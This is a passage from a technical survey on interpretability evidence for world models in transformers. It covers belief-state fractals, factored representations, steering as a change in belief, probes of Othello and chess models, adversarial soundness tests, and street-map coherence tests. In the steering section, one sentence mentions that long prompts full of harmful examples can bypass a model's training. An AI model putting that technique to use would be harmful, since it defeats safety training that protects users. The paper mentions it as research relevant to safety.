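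An observer's belief starts at the centre of the triangle, where the three states are equally likely. If the first token is A, the probabilities of the states become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The source may then change state, so the probabilities become 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. If the next token is B, Bayes' rule gives 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. If the tokens had arrived in the order BA, the first two probabilities would be swapped. The observer never becomes certain of the state, because the source may have just changed it.

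Applying the update for token A to every point in the triangle produces a smaller triangle near the A corner, with about 35% of the original area. The updates for B and C do the same near the other two corners. Every context ends in one of the three tokens, so every belief must lie in one of these smaller triangles. If the context has at least two tokens, the belief before the last token was also in one of them, so the current belief must lie in one of nine still smaller triangles, and so on. As contexts get longer, the belief states trace out a fractal, a pattern containing distorted copies of itself at ever smaller scales.

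### The same triangle inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues used a small transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, trained only to predict the next token. They ran it on every possible sequence up to its ten-token limit, calculated the correct belief for each context, and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely matched the fractal.

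As a control, they repeated the fit after shuffling the beliefs among the contexts. The target points still formed the same fractal, but the best linear map now sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was about the same as in the original fit. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the prediction loss fell.

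These checks show that the activations contain the beliefs, but any network that predicts this source well must contain the same information in some form. If the belief gives state A a probability of $p$, the next token is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659$p$, so the next-token distribution determines the belief. The criteria for a world model described earlier exclude descriptions that we could read directly from the output, as we can here. However, the beliefs need not be a linear function of the activations, because the last layer has to produce logits, which are related to probabilities by a logarithm.

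A better test requires different beliefs that lead to the same next-token distribution. Shai and colleagues used the source mentioned earlier, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their "exclusive or" (XOR), a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who knows that a new group of three is about to begin expects 0 and 1 equally, and so does an observer who knows that a group has just begun with 0. But only the second observer knows that the next two tokens will match.

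This source has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, which lie in four dimensions. No single layer of the trained transformer represented the belief states well, but the concatenated residual streams of all the layers did. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of belief states in the network's representation. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variation in these represented distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-token distributions explained only 31%.

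The linear map was chosen to reproduce the beliefs, so the high figure follows from the quality of the fit. The more important result is that the activations allowed such a fit, even though many of the distinctions between beliefs don't affect the next prediction. The last layer at each position only has to produce the next-token distribution, so distinctions that matter later can disappear before that layer, provided that later positions can read them from earlier layers. This would explain why the distinctions are spread across layers. Shai and colleagues report the shuffled and held-out checks only for the three-state source. Those checks would have been even more useful here, because joining the layers gives the regression many more input variables.

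They did not test how the transformer updates its beliefs, or whether it uses what the linear map finds.

### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating processes tokens one after another, but an attention layer processes all positions at once. What it copies from each position depends on the vector there, which in the first layer contains only the token and its position. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what the best update would be under this constraint.

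Their answer starts from the belief before any context, $\pi$, and adds a separate correction for each token. Each correction is the change in belief that the token would cause if it were the only one the observer had seen. In their main example, the three-state source is noisier than before. It stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the favourite token with probability 0.6. A token's influence then shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with every step, and the belief after $d$ tokens is approximately

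$$\hat\eta_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} 0.55^{\,d-s}\,\bigl(\eta^{(z_s)} - \pi\bigr)$$

where $z_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $\eta^{(z_s)}$ is the belief after seeing that token alone. For a few contexts, the two methods give state A these probabilities:

| Context | Exact update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AB | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
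| A long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overstates the effect of repeated evidence. An observer learns less from a third A than from the first, because the observer already expects it, but the sum cannot reflect this.

The formula has the same structure as an attention head. The corrections correspond to the values that the head copies, and the powers of 0.55 correspond to its attention weights, apart from an overall scale. The formula therefore predicts that the values should form three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle, and that the attention weights should decay exponentially with distance, whatever the tokens are. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in a trained single-layer transformer. After attention, the activations formed a fractal different from that of the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer, which can apply a nonlinear function,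 then transformed it into a fractal very close to the correct one.

If the source usually changes state at each step, a token that is evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, so the token's influence alternates in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so in the theory several heads handle this case together, and their outputs are summed.

This explains much more than a successful probe does, because it describes what each part of the network contributes. But it concerns one family of sources, chosen because it is easy to analyse. In the XOR source, an earlier token on its own gives no information about the current state, so a sum of separate corrections would ignore all but the latest token. A transformer has to combine tokens to get any information from the earlier ones.

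### Many hidden variables at once

Most texts depend on many hidden variables, such as the language, the topic and the writer's mood. A belief about all of them together has to cover every combination of their values, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

Separate beliefs about many variables take far fewer numbers to store than a joint belief. Suppose one variable has its first value with probability 0.8, and another has its first value with probability 0.3. If the two are independent, we can calculate the probabilities of all four combinations (0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14) from those two numbers. A joint belief over the four combinations would generally need three numbers. For 20 variables with three values each, separate beliefs need only 40 numbers.

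In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers store beliefs about independent sources separately or jointly. They ran five such sources side by side, three of them versions of Mess3 and two of them processes whose memory behaves like a single quantum bit. The belief about each source varies in two dimensions, so separate storage needs 10 dimensions, while joint storage needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Each combination of the five outputs became one of 432 tokens. The transformer saw only the token's arbitrary number, with no sign that it had five parts.

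After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, while joint storage would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered the belief about each source, and the directions used for different sources were nearly perpendicular. This separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any attention. The network in the main experiment had a residual stream of 120 numbers, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The five-source experiment shows that a model can use fewer dimensions than the source has states when the source splits into independent parts. Shai and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that a model with the lowest possible loss would need as many dimensions as states.

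The parts don't have to be completely independent. In another experiment, each source's rules depended on what the sources before it in a chain had just emitted. Separate beliefs are still enough, because the tokens reveal those outputs, so the observer can update each belief on its own. The transformer again used about 10 dimensions.

To make separate storage inadequate, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the different sources become connected. If later evidence suggests that one part of a token was genuine, the other four parts probably were too. Ten dimensions cannot represent these connections, but at every noise level the networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise, the activations stayed at about 10 dimensions. With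 more noise, they slowly expanded into more dimensions, which lowered the loss.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate storage, a tendency that comes from the network and its training rather than from the data. The early compression fits this view but could have a simpler cause. If tracking the sources separately removes most of the avoidable loss, the network would learn to do that first anyway. The output layer may also favour separate storage, because it computes logits as sums, and for independent sources the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of five terms, one for each source. Recurrent networks, which have the same kind of output layer, also tended towards separate storage, though less clearly at some sizes.

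As with the single Mess3 source, the next-token distribution determines the belief about each part. The experiment therefore shows how transformers arrange several beliefs, but not whether they keep distinctions that affect only tokens after the next one.

### A hidden variable planted in prose

Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known variable to text that a language model wrote.

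The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable features of text. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, arranged them in a ring, and steered the model along one of them at every token. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each stay lasted 20 tokens on average. This produced about 102 million tokens of fairly natural prose with a hidden variable, the active direction, that readers would not notice.

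A transformer with 110 million parameters learned from scratch to predict this text. For comparison, Jerpelea calculated the exact posterior over the eight states from the known rules of the ring and the probability Gemma gives each token under each of the eight kinds of steering.

A linear probe on the new model's best layer explained about half of the variation in the exact posterior ($R^2 = 0.49$). The state the probe rated most probable was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the exact posterior, which is the upper limit.

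Two other models help explain these figures. One was trained on text that Gemma wrote without steering. Its probe did poorly on the posterior but identified the current state more often than chance, presumably because ordinary text contains the same eight features. The other was trained on steered text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states instead of a neighbour. On the ring text, its probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. A model can therefore do nearly as well as the main model by recognising the current state from the recent words, without having learned the ring.

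Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to knowledge of which states can follow which. That knowledge is useless before the variable first changes, and the two models did equally well on that part of each document. We would expect this if the main model combines its earlier belief with new evidence, but the difference is small and comes from a single set of trained models.

A belief is a distribution over the states, but each state also has its own average activation, and Jerpelea tested whether these averages lie on a ring. They appeared in the correct order around a circle, but this could have been an artefact, because activations just after a change may still contain traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour, so the traces would pull neighbouring averages together. Jerpelea therefore recalculated the averages using only tokens before the first change.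 The circle was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, but a search for a circular pattern in any plane found one that explained 38% of the variation between the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring, the true order fitted best, whereas it ranked near the middle in the two comparison models. Jerpelea did not intervene on the circle, so we don't know whether the model uses it.

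### Searching for beliefs nobody planted

In a model trained on ordinary text, researchers don't know which hidden variables to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for the shapes directly. Levinson grouped the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into clusters, then tested whether the activations in each cluster filled a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. On a small transformer trained on five sources like those above, this method recovered all five without labels, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates.

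A set of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief. For example, one feature might be active for formal text, another for conversational text and a third for instructions, each in its own region. The best single feature might then predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. If the position represents a mixture of possibilities, it should predict better than any one feature. Levinson tested this separately on activations near the corners and in the interior. Three clusters passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two clusters passed both tests, so five of the 13 passed at least one.

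Levinson also ran the tests on three null clusters, made by grouping features at random and keeping the groups that passed the same geometric screening. According to the caption of the results table, one null cluster passed in the interior, but according to the table's rows, the main text and the abstract, none did. Even zero passes out of three would be weak evidence that real clusters are more likely to pass. If null clusters were just as likely to pass as real ones, and five of the 16 clusters passed in total, all three null clusters would fail about 29% of the time.

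Only one cluster had both a predictive advantage and some causal support. Its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner, another language model judged that 42% of the continuations matched that corner's description, the highest score of any cluster. The null clusters scored between 15% and 36%, which overlaps with the scores of most real clusters. The second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unsteered text.

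This cluster passed the predictive test only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief divided between several states should help most, the best single feature predicted better. The cluster with the strongest predictive results passed both tests, but Levinson could not find a consistent meaning for its corners and suggests that its 26 features may combine several overlapping distinctions. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and says that confirming them would require texts with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

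### Beliefs on a curve

Some hidden variables are continuous, and a triangle can't represent beliefs about them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999. The numbers came from a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) the model had to infer. The model's tokeniser treats each of these numbers as one token, so the next-token distribution directly gives the probability the model assigns to each number. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the true one.

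When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations lay along a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the earliest layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked poorly on means further along the curve, so no single direction represented a higher mean along the whole curve.

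The mean and standard deviation can be read from the model's output, so these curves show how the model encodes its predictions rather than a hidden belief behind them. The curves still matter for interventions. To move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, a standard method takes the average activations for means of 300 and 700 and adds half the difference between them to the model's activation. Because the path between those averages is curved, the point halfway along the straight line between them lies off the path, and need not correspond to any normal distribution with the original standard deviation of 100. When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line, the output reached a mean of 500, but its standard deviation became much larger than 100. When they followed the curve, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

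They also tested how the model responds to a sudden change. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300, the rest had a mean of 700, and the standard deviation was 100 throughout. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700. Their spread widened after the change and took about 300 numbers to return to normal.

An observer certain that all the numbers came from one fixed normal distribution would adapt far more slowly. By the paper's formulas, after 300 new numbers this observer would still expect a mean of about 392, with a standard deviation of about 196. Sarfati and colleagues therefore say that the model does not behave like an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions. But, as with the coin-toss tests in the previous section, a Bayesian who allowed for a changing source would behave differently, and here would also adapt quickly. When the list switched back and forth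 several times, the model responded faster to later switches, as such an observer would after learning that switches are common.

### Steering as a change in belief

If activations represent beliefs, steering them should have effects similar to those of evidence in the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the model should answer as a particular character, and let $x$ be a context containing $N$ example answers that fit the character. Steering adds $m$ times a fixed direction to the activations. The formula for the logarithm of the odds is

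$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{1 - P(c \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ represents the prior, $a$ the strength of steering and $\gamma$ the strength of each example. By Bayes' rule, independent examples would add equal amounts to the log-odds. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes later examples count for less, which matches earlier measurements of language models but doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

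With the invented values $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability that an unsteered model answers in character is 12% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering with $m = 1$ reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to four, and steering with $m = -1$ increases it to 36. A modest amount of steering can therefore greatly change how many examples the model needs before its behaviour switches.

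Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 (8B), using yes-or-no questions about five characters. Three of these had harmful traits, such as psychopathy, that post-training normally suppresses. They gave the model up to 128 examples and built the steering directions from differences between average activations. They then fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's average behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at the halfway point. These predictions could help with safety, since long prompts full of harmful examples are a known way to bypass a model's training.

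The formula describes how steering and context combine, but the fit doesn't show that steering changes a prior. Steering adds a constant to the log-odds, which we could equally well describe as extra evidence. The formula also has four adjustable numbers and covers only choices between a hypothesis and its opposite. Very strong steering broke the pattern, as we might expect if the activations leave the region where a straight direction has a consistent meaning. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect on behaviour.

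## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

Researchers can judge whether a probe has recovered the state of the world correctly only if they know that state. In a board game, a model can learn from lists of moves without seeing the board, and a short program can replay the same moves to find the exact position. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason.

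Games are also simpler than the noisy sources of the previous section, because a list of moves leads to only one position and the correct belief is certain. Many positions allow the same legal moves, so a model's next-move distribution is not enough to recover the whole board.

Much of this research uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap opposing discs in a straight or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. If black opens at C5, the disc on D5 turns black. If white replies at C6, that disc turns white again. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but the move list, "C5, C6", does not mention D5.

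### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and the tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%.

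"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained on Othello moves had memorised games by training another on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the new network's top prediction was still an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Using a small nonlinear network as the probe lowered the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe still misclassified about 25% of squares on the untrained network, so it could not work out the board from the information about moves that random weights preserve.

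To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations at the last position until the probe's output for a chosen square changed. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially strong evidence for an internal board, because no game in the training data could have shown which moves are legal in such a position.

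### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network represents the board linearly when squares are labelled relative to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%.

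Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m\,t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product in all four cases. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when the network stores both numbers perfectly. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, which would explain its success. The network's encoding also suits the game, since the rules are the same for both players and one set of calculations can serve both.

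The linear representation made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

They also traced part of the calculation and found that attention heads in the first layer copy information from earlier moves to later ones about which squares players have used. After this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found such heads even in a single-layer transformer.

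The linear directions that encode the board share structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and disc ownership as separate concepts instead of giving every combination of the two its own unrelated direction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted a probe of this kind with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probe. It classified 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary probe. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

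### Chess and the skill of the players

Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the network trained on human Othello games, so it was unclear whether a model needs millions of random games to learn to represent the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with models trained on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, read one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

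A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six piece types for either player. Its accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

To test the internal board, Karvonen found the piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the move list unchanged. The edit was meant to make the model choose moves that would be legal on a board without that piece, and the share of such moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. In one example, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

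Human games have another hidden variable, the players' skill. The text never gives their ratings, but stronger players choose different moves, so estimating skill improves prediction. Karvonen trained a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on an untrained network.

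Karvonen then subtracted the average activations for weak players from those for strong players and used the difference to steer the model. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, adding the difference raised the larger model's score (counting a draw as half a win) only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it had a much larger effect, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these openings as played by weak players, so the model may have played badly after them because it was predicting how weak players would continue.

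### What a probe can establish

The move list determines the board, so any activations that preserve the moves also contain the board in some form. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the position from the moves even if the network had never computed it. Researchers use several different checks to rule this out.

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can recover from random mixtures of the input. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and many pieces stay where they started for much of the game, so a probe can reach 75% accuracy with little information about the position. Karvonen's 99.6% is impressive because it is far above this baseline.

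Neither check shows that the network uses the information, which is why the edits to the board matter. A failed probe can also mislead. The linear probes for black and white tested the wrong description of the board, so their failure wrongly suggested that Othello-GPT had no linear code for the board.

### One procedure or many local rules?

The network has to reconstruct the Othello board from the moves at each point in the game, doing much of the work in parallel. Starting with the opening position and updating it after every move can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't simply update the board it computed after the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, which the early layers at the next move cannot read.

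Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that OthelloGPT works out the board position with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often correct, because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move may instead have trapped discs in another direction, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

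Researchers also looked for neurons (single entries in the feed-forward layers) that detect patterns making a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single move detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps the model predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

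Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They described each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

To test the descriptions, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make the same square legal and switched off the neurons for one of them. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where only that pattern was present, and in 0.8% of cases where only the other pattern was present. The effect is specific, but the move usually kept much of its probability, and they conclude that other mechanisms also contribute.

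This does not count against a world model under the definition given earlier, which does not specify how the network calculates its internal variables. The decision trees are even evidence for an internal board, since they mostly test which squares are "mine", "yours" or "empty". They worked about as well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the one that probes read from the network.

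A network that uses many local operations may still be carrying out a compact procedure. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that a circuit for adding numbers in parallel also looks like many simple, separate operations. If one short description generates the rules for all squares, the network may have learned a single algorithm that it applies to every square at once. Lin and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. The local-rules account still matters for reliability, because rules that are only usually right can fail together in an unusual position.

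Nanda and colleagues found a more direct challenge late in the game. From about move 30, the legal moves often first ranked highest in an earlier layer than the one where probes first read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use both its internal board and shortcuts.

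### Reading attention as a causal graph

Probes for the board say little about how earlier moves affect later ones. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, presented at a conference in 2025, tried to read these connections from attention. They start from linear causal models like those of Butkus and Kriegeskorte. If $X$ lists the variables, $G$ the weights of their direct causes and $U$ the noise, then

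$$X = GX + U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}U$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An attention head similarly computes its output $Z = AV$ by applying the attention weights $A$ to the values $V$. Dividing each row of $A$ by its diagonal entry gives a matrix of the same form as $(I-G)^{-1}$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. Rohekar and colleagues equate the two. On this reading, the attention that one move pays to an earlier one measures the earlier move's total influence, both direct and through the moves between them.

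They use these weights to calculate which moves are independent of each other once other moves are taken into account, and draw a separate causal graph for each game. In one Othello example, the graph correctly linked a move to the earlier move that had flipped the disc it needed. They also define a confidence score, which is high when the statistical tests clearly separate dependent from independent moves.

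One study took models trained on human games of Othello and chess and tested them on games of random legal moves, which look very different. The Othello model chose a legal next move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. Its confidence score was higher when the next move was legal, and the difference was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves. With raw attention weights alone, the difference was significant only at 20 moves. Removing attention heads with low scores harmed legal play less than removing those with high scores.

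This evidence does not fully support the interpretation. Every attention head in such a model gives a matrix of the required form, whatever the head has learned, so the algebra cannot show that the weights are causal. Unfamiliar positions might also make both the attention patterns and the predicted moves worse, without either causing the other. Removing heads is an intervention, but it shows only that the high-scoring heads are useful. The graphs connect moves to other moves and do not represent the board, so they could at most complement the evidence from probes.

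### Opponents that look for mistakes

An error rate per move can make a model look more reliable than it is over a whole game. When Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 Othello games from the network's probabilities, 115 contained an illegal move. That is only about 0.2% of moves, because each game has nearly 60.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for mistakes deliberately. They call a model sound if its chosen move $m(s)$ is legal after every legal sequence $s$. One illegal reply is enough to disprove soundness. In their tests, an adversary plays white and makes only legal moves, while the model plays black and always chooses its most probable move. The strongest adversary looks one move ahead and picks the legal move $a$ that maximises

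$$\max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $W(sa)$ is the set of legal replies and $M(b \mid sa)$ is the model's probability for reply $b$. In other words, it steers the game towards positions where some illegal reply is most likely.

They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Those trained on the largest sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The adversaries then took over after 1,000 different openings of ten moves from each model's training games. For two models trained only to predict the next token, these were the shares of games in which the model eventually made an illegal move:

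| How the adversary chooses its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Same human-game model, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Maximises the error of a board probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Plays the move the model finds least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
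| Plays the move the model finds most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The model trained on human games looked much safer at first, but random openings removed most of its advantage. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this model normally keeps games close to those in its training data because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

Soundness is a demanding standard that a person playing chess from a list of moves, without seeing the board, would sometimes fail too, and an approximate world model can contain errors. The test does show that high accuracy on ordinary games is weak evidence of accuracy in rare positions, where an internal board would be most useful. Some models also failed suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence against an abstract board that works at any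 length. A simpler explanation is that the networks had never learned to use the position numbers for later moves.

Their other conclusion, that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of the models, is less well supported. Confusing the board probe was a poor way to cause illegal moves. Even when that attack succeeded against the two models in the table, the chosen move was usually illegal on the decoded board. Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves barely helped. But their probes read the last layer, after which only a linear map to the logits remains, so a network that uses its board to find legal moves must do most of that computation in earlier layers. In Karvonen's eight-layer chess model, deleting a piece from the internal board at one middle layer raised the share of moves that were legal on the edited board from 41.0% to 85.5%, while the same edit at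 the last layer gave 42.5%.

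## Street maps and planetary orbits: testing whether the internal model is coherent

The chess models made legal moves at a high rate, but an adversary could still lead them into illegal ones. In other games, a high rate of legal moves is even weaker evidence of a coherent internal model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with space is a legal move.

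A program that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 is right whenever no column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high and every combination of heights is equally common, no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$ of positions, or 99.3%. This program would do very well on a test of legal moves, although it stores nothing about the position.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it also generates exactly the legal longer sequences. The Connect-4 program shows that a model can come very close to meeting this condition without representing the state at all.

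### Continuations that tell states apart

Their tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states, where the current state and the next token determine the state that follows. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, for any two states in the smallest description of such a world, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. Causal states, described earlier, are based on the same idea but are distinguished by the probabilities of continuations rather than their legality.

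The continuation that separates two states may be long. Suppose column 3 contains 997 discs on one board and 998 on another, and the other columns are the same on both and nearly empty. Both boards allow the same sequences of one or two moves. The shortest sequence that separates them is 3, 3, 3, because the third disc fits only on the first board.

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted by a model if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, such as 1%. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other, and let $M$ be the continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after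 the second. The distinction recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

Distinction precision, conversely, is the share of the model's own shortest separating continuations that actually separate the states. The Connect-4 program gets a perfect score on the compression test because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is zero, so a model has to do well on both the compression and distinction tests.

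### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N, NW, E". The start and end points came from real taxi rides. The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths between these points, 31 million shortest paths computed after random changes to the street lengths, and 91 million random walks.

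The models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of points, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. They did much less well on the new tests:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
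| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always separated different states, but half the time it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. On the resulting map, some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and some passed over other streets. For comparison, the researchers randomly changed turns in correct routes at the same rate as the model made errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the distortion.

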